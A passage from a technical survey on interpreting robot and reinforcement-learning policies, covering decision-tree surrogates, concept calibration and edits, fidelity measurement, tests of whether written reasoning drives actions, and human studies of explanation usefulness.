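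Geurts and Wehenkel made thresholds more stable by finding the range of thresholds that separate the cases nearly as well as the best one, then taking its midpoint. For samples of 50, this reduced the threshold's standard deviation from 91 to 35. However, the thresholds were too low by 49 on average, and the finished trees were larger. Printing the nearest training values on either side of each threshold would be simpler, and would show the engineer whether 0.555 fell in a gap between them.

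In both mistakes, the network gave a true concept too low a value. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but there are two reasons to expect one. The vision-language model that labelled the training images had instructions to answer 0 when uncertain. Almudévar and colleagues also note that separate yes-or-no classifiers for mutually exclusive options tend towards "no". ConceptTree treats the bread's location this way, with separate concepts for the surface, the microwave and the plate. A single location concept whose probabilities add up to 1 across the options would avoid this bias.

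### Calibration and fixed thresholds

A concept value is calibrated if it matches how often the concept is true. If the values for "bread inside microwave" are calibrated, the bread is inside in 80 per cent of the images with a value of 0.8. The usual correction, Platt scaling, passes the network's score z through a sigmoid σ(az + b), with a and b fitted to labelled images, preferably ones the network was not trained on. Ragkousis and Parbhoo apply it before they fit trees to concept values, and argue that it is crucial for people to understand the rules.

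ConceptTree already contains a sigmoid of this form, which Wen and colleagues describe as calibration. But they fit its two parameters together with the rest of the concept layer, on the training images and partly to reduce the skill loss, so its outputs may not match frequencies in new images. They don't report testing this. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) found that several concept models that rely on vision-language models for their labels, including two that Wen and colleagues compared with ConceptTree, were seldom well calibrated. A method that added a small number of human labels did best on all but one dataset.

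Calibration would make the path easier to understand but might not change the choice. Platt scaling normally keeps the values in the same order, so a tree fitted to the calibrated values can divide the training frames exactly as before, with only the numbers in its tests changed. If the bread is inside in 80 per cent of images with a value near 0.555 and in 82 per cent of those near 0.578, the path would show a probability of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.82. The robot would still select the wrong skill, but the engineer could see that the network's output meant the bread was probably inside and that the threshold was unusually high.

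Fixing every threshold at 0.5 would change the choices. The bread reading would pass, while the cabinet reading of 0.20 would still fail. It would also cause new mistakes, because an open cabinet with a value between 0.29 and 0.5 passes the learned threshold but would fail the fixed one. Without calibration, passing a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean "probably true" any more than passing 0.578 does. Calibration and a fixed threshold of 0.5 work best together, because a "yes" would then mean that the concept is more likely true than false, which is how most people would read it.

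A threshold other than 0.5 can still be reasonable when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly answering "yes" is four times as bad as wrongly answering "no", the best threshold for a calibrated probability is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. But ConceptTree's training procedure receives no information about which mistake is worse, so there is no reason to interpret the 0.578 threshold as a sign of caution.

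### What an edit proves

The bread edit shows that the trained tree selects "close the microwave" when the bread value is 1.0 and the other values stay the same. Since the tree runs the robot, this is a fact about the policy. Establishing something similar for a black-box policy would require an experiment on the network or the scene. The edit doesn't repair the concept layer, so the next image like this one will probably get a similarly wrong value. The edit may also remove leaked information that the tree was using.

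The procedure also requires someone to know the right skill for step 2 and the true state of the concept for step 5. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the expert's fixed sequence supplied the skill. In ordinary use, a person has to notice the mistake, and people often don't correct it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants could edit the concept values of a model that supported their decisions. Even among those who made at least one edit, the fitted results imply that a typical participant edited values in about 35 per cent of trials where the model had detected the concepts wrongly, and in about 10 per cent where it had detected them correctly.

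An engineer who doesn't know the right skill can still work out which concept to check first. *Measuring What Matters* describes a score for this purpose:

q(1 − q) × |h(1) − h(0)| / cost

Here q is the concept's predicted probability, and h(1) and h(0) are the model's outputs when the concept is set to true and to false. The first factor is largest when the network is least certain. For a tree, the second factor can be 1 if the two settings lead to different skills and 0 otherwise.

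In the small tree, "bread inside microwave" scores 0.555 × 0.445 = 0.247, assuming equal costs. If "bread on counter" has a value of 0.05, it scores 0.048, and the door scores 0 because the path never reaches the door test. "Bread inside microwave" therefore ranks first, without anyone having to say which skill was right. The score works less well when the network is confidently wrong. A true concept with a value of 0.02 would score at most 0.02, and the engineer might never check it.

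Wen and colleagues show one successful edit for each of their four tasks. Because they chose the examples, these don't indicate how often the method works. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows what a proper measurement looks like. Its researchers used concept labels to edit the values for every image in two test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers changed |
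|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Bird photographs | 76.5% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

For the birds, the edits therefore corrected about 830 wrong answers and made about 440 correct ones wrong. A collection of successful examples would have left out the second number. In one of the jointly trained models that Koh and colleagues tested, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones even increased the overall error slightly.

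Wen and colleagues could measure this for ConceptTree from their existing data, because they recorded the wrong choices during evaluation. If the Coffee trees chose correctly about 82 per cent of the time, as estimated earlier, that task alone would provide about fifty wrong choices. For each one, a person could check whether the network had misread the concept that the procedure identified and whether a single edit was enough. The same person could also correct misread concepts behind right choices to see how many of those choices depended on a misreading.

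### Tests that made no difference

A scene has to meet every condition on a path to reach the leaf at its end, but some of those conditions may be irrelevant to the choice of skill, because other leaves may select the same skill. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, make this precise. A set of conditions is sufficient if it guarantees the choice whatever the values of the other inputs. It is minimal if removing any one condition breaks the guarantee. A path is redundant if its conditions are sufficient but not minimal.

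The small tree contains an example. When the bread is on the counter next to a closed microwave, the path has three conditions:

1. The bread is not inside the microwave.
2. The bread is on the counter.
3. The microwave door is closed.

The tree selects "open the microwave". If the bread were not on the counter, the path would end one test earlier, at the same skill. The second condition therefore makes no difference, and the first and third are enough.

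A program can find such conditions by comparing the path with every path to a different skill. The path to "close the microwave" conflicts with this one only over whether the bread is inside. The path to "move the bread into the microwave" conflicts with it only over whether the door is open. An explanation has to keep at least one conflicting condition for each of the other paths, so it needs both of these and can drop the one about the counter.

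If the network had wrongly reported that the bread was on the counter, an engineer who read the whole path would find an error that had no effect on the choice. Training the network on more images of bread on counters might improve it but would not change what the robot did in that scene.

Redundant paths are common. Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two programs and found that, on average, 32 per cent of the paths were redundant with one program and 47 per cent with the other. Finding and removing the unnecessary conditions took well under a second per tree on average. Optimising trees for small size and accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same researchers examined published examples of such trees and found that 55 to 75 per cent of their paths were redundant. One path had five tests where two would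 have been enough.

They also prove that some rules make redundancy unavoidable. Suppose a robot has to stop whenever any of ten warning lights is on. Any tree that implements this rule correctly has a path on which the first nine lights checked are off and the tenth is on, although the tenth light alone is enough to make the robot stop.

These figures may not apply to ConceptTree, which uses a different program and has more possible outcomes than many of the datasets. The Fruits-Snacks trees have just enough leaves for one per skill. In such a tree, every concept on a path matters because changing the answer to any test leads to a different skill. The Coffee trees have about 56 leaves for eight skills, or about seven per skill, so their paths could contain many more redundant concepts.

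The method can also shorten an explanation by ruling out combinations that can't occur. If the bread can't be on the counter and inside the microwave at once, the path to "move the bread into the microwave" needs only "bread on the counter" and "door open". This is correct for the real scene, but a network can wrongly detect the bread in both places, and the tree would then select "close the microwave". An engineer looking for a misreading should therefore keep the test for whether the bread is inside the microwave.

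Izza and colleagues also define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of inputs whose values would have to change for the outcome to change. An engineer can adapt this to find edits. For each leaf that selects the right skill, they list the current values that conflict with its path, then take the shortest list. In the earlier example with two misreadings, that list contains both the door and the bread on the counter, so the engineer finds both errors in one round. The shortest list may belong to a different leaf from the one that Wen and colleagues' procedure picks, because a path that splits from the wrong one at its last test can still have several more tests after that. The edits in the shortest list also have to match the camera image before the engineer treats them as the diagnosis.

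### How the robot carries out the skill

A decision path ends with the name of a skill. If the tree selects "close the microwave" and the gripper misses the door, the path doesn't explain why. The low-level policy, which controls the movement using camera images and readings of the arm's position, is still a black box.

Wen and colleagues report that such skills can reach a success rate above 90 per cent after about an hour of training on the real robot. If each skill worked exactly 90 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the robot would complete all seven skills of Heat-Bread in 48 per cent of runs and all eleven skills of Coffee in 31 per cent, even if every choice of skill were correct. Every failed run would then come from the execution of a skill, which the decision path does not cover.

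The concepts can still help separate the two kinds of failure, because the network reads the scene again after each skill. If the robot has just run "close the microwave" and both the new value and the image show an open door, the engineer knows that the low-level policy failed. To find out why the gripper missed, they would have to examine that policy with other methods, such as heat maps or probes.

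## Testing whether the explanation is true of the policy

Editing a concept in a surrogate changes only the surrogate's prediction, and the network keeps running the robot as before. So what an engineer needs to test depends on which model controls the robot.

| Arrangement | What is already certain | What needs a test | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree runs the robot | the path shows how the concept values led to the skill | whether the values mean what their names say | compare them with human labels and look for leakage |
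| A surrogate imitates a network | the path shows how the surrogate chose | whether the network makes the same choices for the same reasons | measure fidelity, then change the scene |
| Accurate probes read concepts from a network | the activations contain the information | whether the network uses it | change the activations or the scene |

### Measuring agreement

A single fidelity figure for all recorded choices, also called action agreement, can hide a complete failure on a rare skill. Suppose a surrogate for the bread task matches the network everywhere except that it never selects "move the bread onto the plate". That skill accounts for ten of the seventy choices in ten runs, so agreement is still 86 per cent. If agreement were calculated separately for the situations in which the policy chose each skill, it would be 100 per cent for the other four skills and 0 per cent for this one.

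Small samples are another problem, because a surrogate that matches all seventy choices could still disagree with the policy about 4 per cent of the time. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the disagreement rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of choices. The true rate could be higher if the ten runs are much alike.

Both measures also depend on whether the network or the surrogate was choosing the skills when the situations arose. An engineer can measure agreement in the situations the surrogate reaches by letting it choose the skills and recording the network's choice at each step, as DAgger does. This measure matters most when the surrogate will replace the network.

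One can also measure task success with the tree choosing skills in place of the network. This shows whether the tree controls the robot well, but not whether it describes the network accurately. On CALVIN, for instance, SkillTree's final tree outscored the policy it was copied from.

### From single choices to whole runs

A surrogate that agrees with the network on 95 per cent of choices sounds dependable. In a task with nine choices, such as Cola, and with independent errors, the chance that it matches the network all the way through is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. The expected completion rate, with the network's choices counted as correct, is

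(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) / 9 = 0.78

because a choice counts only if it and all the choices before it match.

Real errors are seldom independent, since a tree that misjudges a scene will probably misjudge it in every run. If all the mismatches occur at one of the nine steps, that step goes wrong in 45 per cent of runs, and the other 55 per cent have no mismatches. The completion rate is then 55 per cent if the bad step is the first and 95 per cent if it is the last, although agreement is 95 per cent in both cases. A list of the scenes where the two models disagree is therefore more useful than the average agreement.

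Anyone who uses a surrogate to explain a particular choice should first check that it selects the skill the robot actually chose.

### High agreement with poor play, and the reverse

SILVER, a method from 2025, explains a policy with Shapley values. These divide the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging how much each input adds to every possible combination of the others. The original method handled only two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to Atari games with up to 18 actions.

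Their version groups game states by their Shapley values, with one group per action, and looks for a state on the boundary between each pair of groups. It then runs the network on those boundary states and fits a surrogate to the resulting actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, so the surrogate is trained on just 36 states.

The results show that agreement with the network can be a poor guide to performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the network 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored higher than the network. This can happen because agreement counts every mismatch equally, whether it loses the game or makes no difference.

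*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary states and fitted surrogates to every state the network visited in its recorded episodes. It also tested networks trained by three methods on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft with four actions. The table gives each surrogate's total reward as a percentage of the original network's.

| Training method of the network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
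|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. It therefore predicts "fire the left engine" (1) for a state halfway between "do nothing" (0) and "fire the main engine" (2).

For the DQN network, the tree agreed with the network on 78.0 per cent of states and logistic regression on 73.0 per cent, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward when run in the network's place. Qian, Zhao and Guo treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That order suits someone who wants to replace the network, but fidelity matters more for explaining it, and even the tree's path leads to a different action from the network's in more than one state in five.

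In *ReShap*, the A2C network for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matches it perfectly. Any fidelity score should therefore appear next to the score of a surrogate that always predicts the most common action. *ReShap* also prints its trees cut to a depth of three but calculates fidelity and reward for the full trees. An engineer should measure the fidelity of the tree that people will read.

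### Changing a concept and watching the choice

A surrogate may test for bread where the network responds to any object, no matter how often the two agree. Finding out which concept the network uses requires changing that concept while keeping the rest the same.

One way is to override the concept. For "bread inside microwave", the engineer replaces the part of the activations that represents the bread with values from scenes where the microwave is empty. Another is to delete the concept's direction from the activations:

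h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the list of activations and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. After the deletion, activations no longer differ along v, so a classifier that uses only that direction cannot distinguish them. The engineer can also leave the network unchanged and take the bread out of the microwave.

Each change to the activations needs to be compared with a random change of the same size. Suppose overriding the bread concept changes the chosen skill in 40 of 50 scenes, but a random change does so in 35. A random change usually alters the choice too, so the override adds little evidence that the bread matters.

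The skill the policy switches to also matters. Suppose the robot was about to close the door on the bread, and the override removes the bread. If the loaf is on the counter, moving it in would be a sensible new choice. Setting the switch with the door open would suggest that the edit had produced activations unlike those of any real scene. Cheng and colleagues describe another check, removing what the explanation marks as unimportant and confirming that performance hardly changes.

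A failed deletion proves less than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

### A Go agent that plays from concepts

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) reports both kinds of test on agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board. The method, PRISM, takes the 128 numbers that an ordinary trained network computes for each board position and sorts the positions into 64 groups by how similar their numbers are. A second, smaller policy then learns to play from the group number alone. Pravetz calls the groups concepts, although they have numbers instead of names.

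In the override test, Pravetz replaced the group number of each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn, and the move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. But the small policy has no other information about the board, so its choice must depend on the group number unless it always prefers the same move. The percentage mainly measures how often different groups lead to different moves, and is not evidence that the original network used the groups.

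The deletion test is more informative. Pravetz chose one group at a time and made the agent play a random legal move whenever the position belonged to that group. Without these random moves, the agent won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

| Group | Share of positions | Games won with random moves in that group |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
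| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Random moves in C47 affected twice as many positions as random moves in C16 but did a fifth of the damage. The number of random moves therefore can't explain the collapse, and something about the positions in C16 must make good play there important. A stricter control would spread the same number of random moves over randomly chosen positions.

The comparison also shows that counting how often a tree tests a concept, as Wen and colleagues did for ConceptTree, is a poor way to measure the concept's importance.

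Until somebody works out what the positions in C16 have in common, though, the result doesn't give people a statement they could check on the board. The groups also matched only weakly when Pravetz repeated the sorting from different random starting points, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Winning games was a weak test of whether a policy responds to the board. In one experiment, a faulty matching between two agents' groups left a policy with the same preferred action in every position, but the policy still won 97.2 per cent of its games. The fixed order of skills in the bread task creates a similar risk.

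### Information that hardly reaches the action

Probes can read many concepts from robot policies with high accuracy. *STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) tested whether the robot's movements respond to such information. The researchers kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". In a harder version, the instruction identified the object only by its position relative to another object.

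They needed a standard for what counts as a changed action, because even a harmless rewording alters the numbers slightly. So they first reworded instructions without changing the meaning and measured the distance between the old and new actions:

D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖

Here a and a′ are the two actions, each a list of seven numbers, and σ gives the usual spread of each number. An action counted as changed if D exceeded the 95th percentile of the distances for rewordings, so about 5 per cent of rewordings also count as changes. The table gives the share of 600 new targets that changed the action.

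| Policy | Target named | Target given by its position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| OpenVLA-LIBERO90 | 5.7% | not reported |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 42.7% | 37.5% |

OpenVLA responded to a different target only slightly more often than to different wording. The size of the change in its action, which can be compared without choosing a threshold, also barely distinguished new targets from rewordings, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.58 (guessing would give 0.5).

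Two sources provide evidence that the information was available. A separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the target from its position in 95.8 per cent of cases, which shows only that the image and the instruction contain the answer. To test OpenVLA itself, Jin and colleagues trained linear probes on its hidden states. When the instruction changed, the target decoded by the probes changed every time, while the action changed in 9.4 per cent of cases. In a subset where the words alone did not reveal the target, the decoded target again changed every time, and the action changed in 6.0 per cent of cases.

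A single action is a small part of a movement, and the arm might start in the same direction for two neighbouring objects. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with targets far apart and let OpenVLA-LIBERO90 run for 20 steps. The new instructions still did not reliably redirect the arm.

The paper does not claim that OpenVLA ignores the information. Probes can decode it, and exchanging activations between cases had little effect in a preliminary experiment, which left the mechanism unresolved. But an engineer who used the decoded target to explain OpenVLA's movements would have been wrong in most of these cases. Octo responded much more strongly, so a result for one policy can't replace a test of another.

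### When the robot writes out its next step

Some robots write a sentence such as "close the microwave" before they act. This seems simpler than any of the explanations above, but how much it reveals depends on how the system is built. If a planner passes the sentence to a separate controller that receives no other instruction, the sentence selects the skill, much as a leaf does in a decision tree. If one network writes the sentence and then produces the movement, the movement can also depend directly on the image and the original instruction.

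*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* defines a test for models that write out their reasoning before acting. The tester replaces one step of the reasoning, has the model regenerate the later steps from it, and checks whether the action changes to match. For example, if a driving model's text is changed from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right to pass the test, even though the image still favours staying in the lane. Text that truly explains an action must agree with it, but agreement alone is not enough evidence, because the model may compute the action in some other way and still write text that fits.

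Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a robot arm. It allows the image to affect the action only through the text, so a robot that used its camera to find the door handle would not meet it. A better requirement for skills is that the text determines which skill the robot carries out, while the image may guide the movement.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) cut the reasoning text off after each step instead of overwriting it, forced the policy to act, and measured how far the action differed from the one it produced after the full text. A large difference suggests that the later steps matter. The difference was small even with no reasoning at all, perhaps because the policy started from a version of OpenVLA that acts without writing out its reasoning. Cutting the text off also doesn't show whether its meaning matters, since the policy might be reacting to the unfamiliar ending.

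In *Do What You Say*, a policy wrote a list of plans, what it had done so far, and a line beginning "Now I need to do". On familiar tasks the written plans were always right, but the text did not reliably predict what the robot would do next. Most failures occurred because the arm did something else, such as grasping the cream cheese after the policy wrote that it would pick up the soup. The researchers then had the policy propose several movements, simulated each one, and carried out the one whose outcome best fitted the text. Success on familiar tasks rose by 8 per cent.

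In 2026, researchers overwrote the reasoning text in experiments on DeepThinkVLA. Besides the rescue experiment described at the start, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports a test in which the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects. On ten tasks in which only language sets the goal, success fell from 97.3 to 76.5 per cent. In an earlier run on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, success fell by 19.3 points in that group and by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the others. The object names in the text therefore affect the robot, mostly where the scene leaves the goal open.

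The rescue result is harder to interpret, because no condition left the reasoning empty. Part of the gain may come from removing misleading text.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* includes that control and another that uses gibberish. The table shows the results for the same 100 episodes, with the share of edited action sequences whose gripper command differed from the original run's.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Successful episodes | Different gripper commands |
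|---|---|---|
| its own reasoning | 86% | 0% |
| corrected reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| grasp state reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| no reasoning | 91% | 18.6% |

The text influences the robot's movement, but apparently not through what it states about the intended action, since gibberish changed the gripper commands more often than reversed intentions (18.8 per cent) did. Without the last two rows, the figure for reversed intentions could be taken as evidence that the robot acts on what it writes. None of the differences in success was significant, but with 100 episodes, effects of up to about ten points remain possible.

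The researchers also compared the policy's statements with its movements. After it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and stayed still in the rest. The 9.0 per cent understates how well the text matches the movements, because the policy writes new text every ten steps and may write that it will grasp something while the arm is still approaching. This delay can't explain why, after the policy wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed in 23.7 per cent of cases and opened in 8.7 per cent.

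Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model in the same study, behaved differently. In one scene it planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green, although it was turning left and the arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text that called for stopping, the predicted path slowed towards a stop. They then used a second model to steer the text towards correct statements while the car drove in simulation. On 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. The same kind of steering made DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip and its intentions much more accurate, but its success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

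Builders who want to use written subtasks as explanations therefore have to run the overwriting test on their own policy. Even if the policy passes, a written subtask describes the policy's choice but not the reason for it.

### Replace the black box or explain it

Some researchers consider all this testing a reason to give up on explaining black boxes. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace that model. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, even if it is right in 90 per cent of them. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to perform worse, at least when the inputs are well structured and meaningful.

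The argument applies well to the bread robot, because its inputs can be named concepts and the engineer usually wants to understand a mistake. High average fidelity doesn't help the engineer much if the surrogate is least accurate in unusual scenes, where the robot is also more likely to make mistakes.

Will Fleisher (2022) defends surrogates in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* by comparing them to idealised models in science, which help people understand their subject even though they misrepresent it in some respects. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the forces between molecules but correctly relates pressure to temperature in ordinary air. By this standard, a tree that leaves out some of a network's behaviour could still describe the main pattern accurately.

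Rudin's side can reasonably answer that people who use the gas law know where it fails, because they have measured gases at high pressures and near condensation. A surrogate deserves similar trust only after somebody has found the scenes where its output differs from the network's, and an average fidelity score doesn't identify those scenes.

Surrogates can also be useful without being trusted, because they provide predictions about the original policy that can be tested. Farooq and Iqbal could not verify their drones' networks directly, so they checked the trees copied from them against 18 requirements. The trees met 16, including all five for safety. They then simulated the original networks and found that the safety figures differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points.

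Someone who agrees with Rudin could reply that the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, and that the drones could fly with the trees instead of the networks. The drones would then capture all the targets slightly less often, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on the mission. Replacing the networks would make the drones easier to verify but not much easier to understand, because the trees would still be too large to read.

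Defenders of surrogates can also point out that a readable policy may contain a black box of its own, such as the network that supplies ConceptTree's concept values. This weakens Rudin's case without refuting it, because a person can check "bread inside microwave" against the camera image but can't do the same with an unnamed activation.

For a robot with a short list of known skills, Rudin has the stronger case whenever a tree performs well enough, because the path through the tree is what produced each choice. There is not yet evidence that trees can replace a general-purpose VLA, and ConceptTree's results on the coffee task were weak. Builders who keep the network can still use a surrogate to get ideas for what to test, as with the spoon in the microwave.

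## Whether people can follow and use the explanations

A decision path can describe the policy accurately and still not help the person who has to repair the robot. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and researchers have run very few.

Such an experiment can test whether participants can predict the robot's next choice from a scene, and whether they can find the cause of a wrong choice, such as opening a microwave that is already open. It can also measure how quickly they answer and how much they say they trust the robot. Finding the cause matters most to an engineer, but good results on the other three measures don't guarantee that participants can do it. For example, people with the tree in front of them can predict a choice by comparing numbers without knowing what the numbers stand for.

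### Why more trust can be a bad sign

Suppose a robot makes 100 choices, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and a supervisor can stop it before it carries one out. These invented figures compare two explanations:

| Explanation | Wrong choices stopped | Right choices stopped |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| reassuring | 5 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| informative | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 |

Both explanations make the supervisor step in less often, so both would probably raise a trust rating, and the reassuring one might raise it more. But with the reassuring explanation, the robot carries out 15 wrong choices instead of 10. One in three of the supervisor's stops is still justified, so the supervisor is no better at telling right choices from wrong ones.

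More trust is sometimes an improvement, for instance when people refuse to use a robot that rarely fails. To show this, a study has to compare people's trust with the robot's actual record. Relying on ratings alone is risky. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, participants could not reliably spot false statements in fluent explanations.

### Two studies with a Ms. Pac-Man tree

Qian and Zhao tested their extension of SILVER on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw four states of the game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose in each state. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

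The abstract reports a substantial improvement in human understanding, but the main text gives no figures for accuracy, time or trust. The study also did not compare the explanation with another one or with no explanation, so it could not show an improvement. The task concerned only the tree, not the network it imitates.

Qian and Zhao also describe a task in which participants watch clips of the network and the surrogate playing and rate their trust in each. These ratings would depend on how well each plays, which has little to do with whether the tree explains the network.

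The later study by Qian and colleagues had 50 participants and the same design. It presents the answers, times and trust ratings as charts, again without a comparison group. According to the paper, the questions are based on its new tree, which tests feature 13 first. But the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could have got past that first test. Those three features appear in the example path that Qian and Zhao had published, and the values are on the same scale, in the thousands. The 50 people therefore seem to have worked with the older tree, so their answers are not evidence about the newer method.

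### Trees, rule lists and a simplified network

In an earlier study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a neural network. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The tree and the list were trained policies that could run on their own, so a participant who worked out their action correctly had predicted what the policy itself would do.

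Participants rated both the tree and the list higher than the network (F(2, 28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001) and were faster with them. The Friedman statistic, which compares how each person's three times rank, was 26. The maximum for 15 people and three policies is 30, so the times must have ranked in nearly the same order for everyone. The tree's lead over the network was larger than the list's in the ratings but smaller in time, although Silva and colleagues report no direct test between the tree and the list.

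They don't report how many predictions were right, so their conclusion that trees are more interpretable is based on opinions, and their conclusion about efficiency is based on times that may include those for wrong answers.

The network was simplified, with weights that could take only two values, to spare participants some of the arithmetic. When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. The tree's advantage therefore seems likely to hold against the full network, but it is an advantage in calculating outputs by hand. Engineers can leave that to a computer, and need to know why an output was wrong.

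### A robot that opens bottles

In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) studied trust in a real robot that had learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. The robot combined a symbolic model of the order of the steps with a haptic model of the forces involved. The experiment compared explanations drawn from these models and had 150 participants. The explanations included a symbolic display, a haptic display and a text summary.

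Detailed real-time displays of the robot's decisions produced more trust than the text summary. But the explanations that produced the most trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottles, so choosing a display for its trust ratings could mislead an engineer. If the robot fails because it grips too weakly, the engineer needs to see the forces, even if most people find the list of steps more convincing.

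### Counting tests instead of asking people

Studies with people take time and money, so some researchers measure the size of an explanation instead. Wang and colleagues fit trees to single neurons and count each tree's paths (vertical size), tests per path (horizontal size) and newly introduced terms (cognitive chunks). "Pole urgency", which combines a pole's angle and speed, would be such a term.

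The evidence for these measures comes mainly from experiments by Lage and colleagues. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments, half on recipes and half on clinical decisions, that varied the length of explanations, the number of new terms and how often variables were repeated. New terms could add around 20 seconds to the response time, and greater length could add around 10. New terms had significant effects in both settings, the number of lines had a significant effect only for recipes, and repeating variables had no significant effect in either setting.

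An earlier paper from the same line of work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), estimates the effects on response time in seconds:

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| one more unit of length | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| one more new term | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| terms left implicit instead of defined | −15.3 | −11.8 |

The last row shows that people were faster when the explanation wrote out the conditions in place than when it defined a new term for them. So inventing a feature such as "urgency is high" may shorten the tree but still slow the reader down. The slowdown is probably smaller for an engineer who uses the same tree every day and learns the term once. It should also be small for "cabinet door open", which needs no definition.

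These changes had little effect on accuracy. People given a harder explanation mostly took longer but still reached the right answer. The number of paths and tests can therefore predict reading time to some extent, but there is no evidence that it predicts whether someone will find a fault.

Even as a measure of reading time, the counts can differ by amounts that hardly matter. On simulated locomotion tasks, the trees of Wang and colleagues averaged 6.00 paths and 4.16 new terms for one type of network, and 5.62 and 3.92 for another. If the reading rates for recipes carried over, the first network type's trees would take about three and a half seconds longer to read.

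The counts also don't depend on what the tests are about. If someone renamed the eleven Heat-Bread concepts "feature 1" to "feature 11", the tree would still have the same number of paths and an average of 3.8 tests per path, but nobody could check those tests against the camera image. Cutting a surrogate to three levels also improves its size score, even if the shorter tree no longer matches the policy.

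### "Feature 4 = 765" and "cabinet door open"

One of the Ms. Pac-Man questions gives feature 12 as 6,892.513, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 2 as 6,187.522. In Qian and Zhao's published tree, all three values are below their thresholds (14,173.283, 2,304.729 and 6,694.608), so anyone who can compare two numbers can find the correct answer, action 7.

In the Fruits-Snacks mistake, the value for "cabinet door open" was 0.20 and the threshold was 0.29. This test is no easier to follow than one on feature 4, but a reader can look at the cabinet, see that it is open and conclude that the network's value is wrong. Participants could not have known if the correct value of feature 4 had been 3,000, because an image network produced the feature and nobody has established what it represents. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this loss of meaning and plan to use vision-language models to obtain features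 that people can understand.

Putting the path into sentences doesn't restore the meaning. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain a path in terms of the game. Its output was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The output also described the state as a "high-certainty scenario", because 99.7 per cent of the recorded states in that leaf had the same action. That figure measures how uniform the network's past choices were, not how certain the network was about this one.

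The decision tree for LunarLander, a simulated landing craft, shows how named inputs help a reader. One path tests whether the craft is descending and how fast it is turning, and ends at "fire the main engine". A reader can compare this with the craft's movement and judge whether the choice makes sense. The study with people didn't include this tree.

Names can also mislead. A reader knows that the meaning of "feature 4" is unclear, but a test on a leaky "cabinet door open" value may lead them to a wrong diagnosis that they hold with more confidence. People will probably diagnose better with names when the values are accurate, but it isn't safe to assume this in general.

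### The study that is missing

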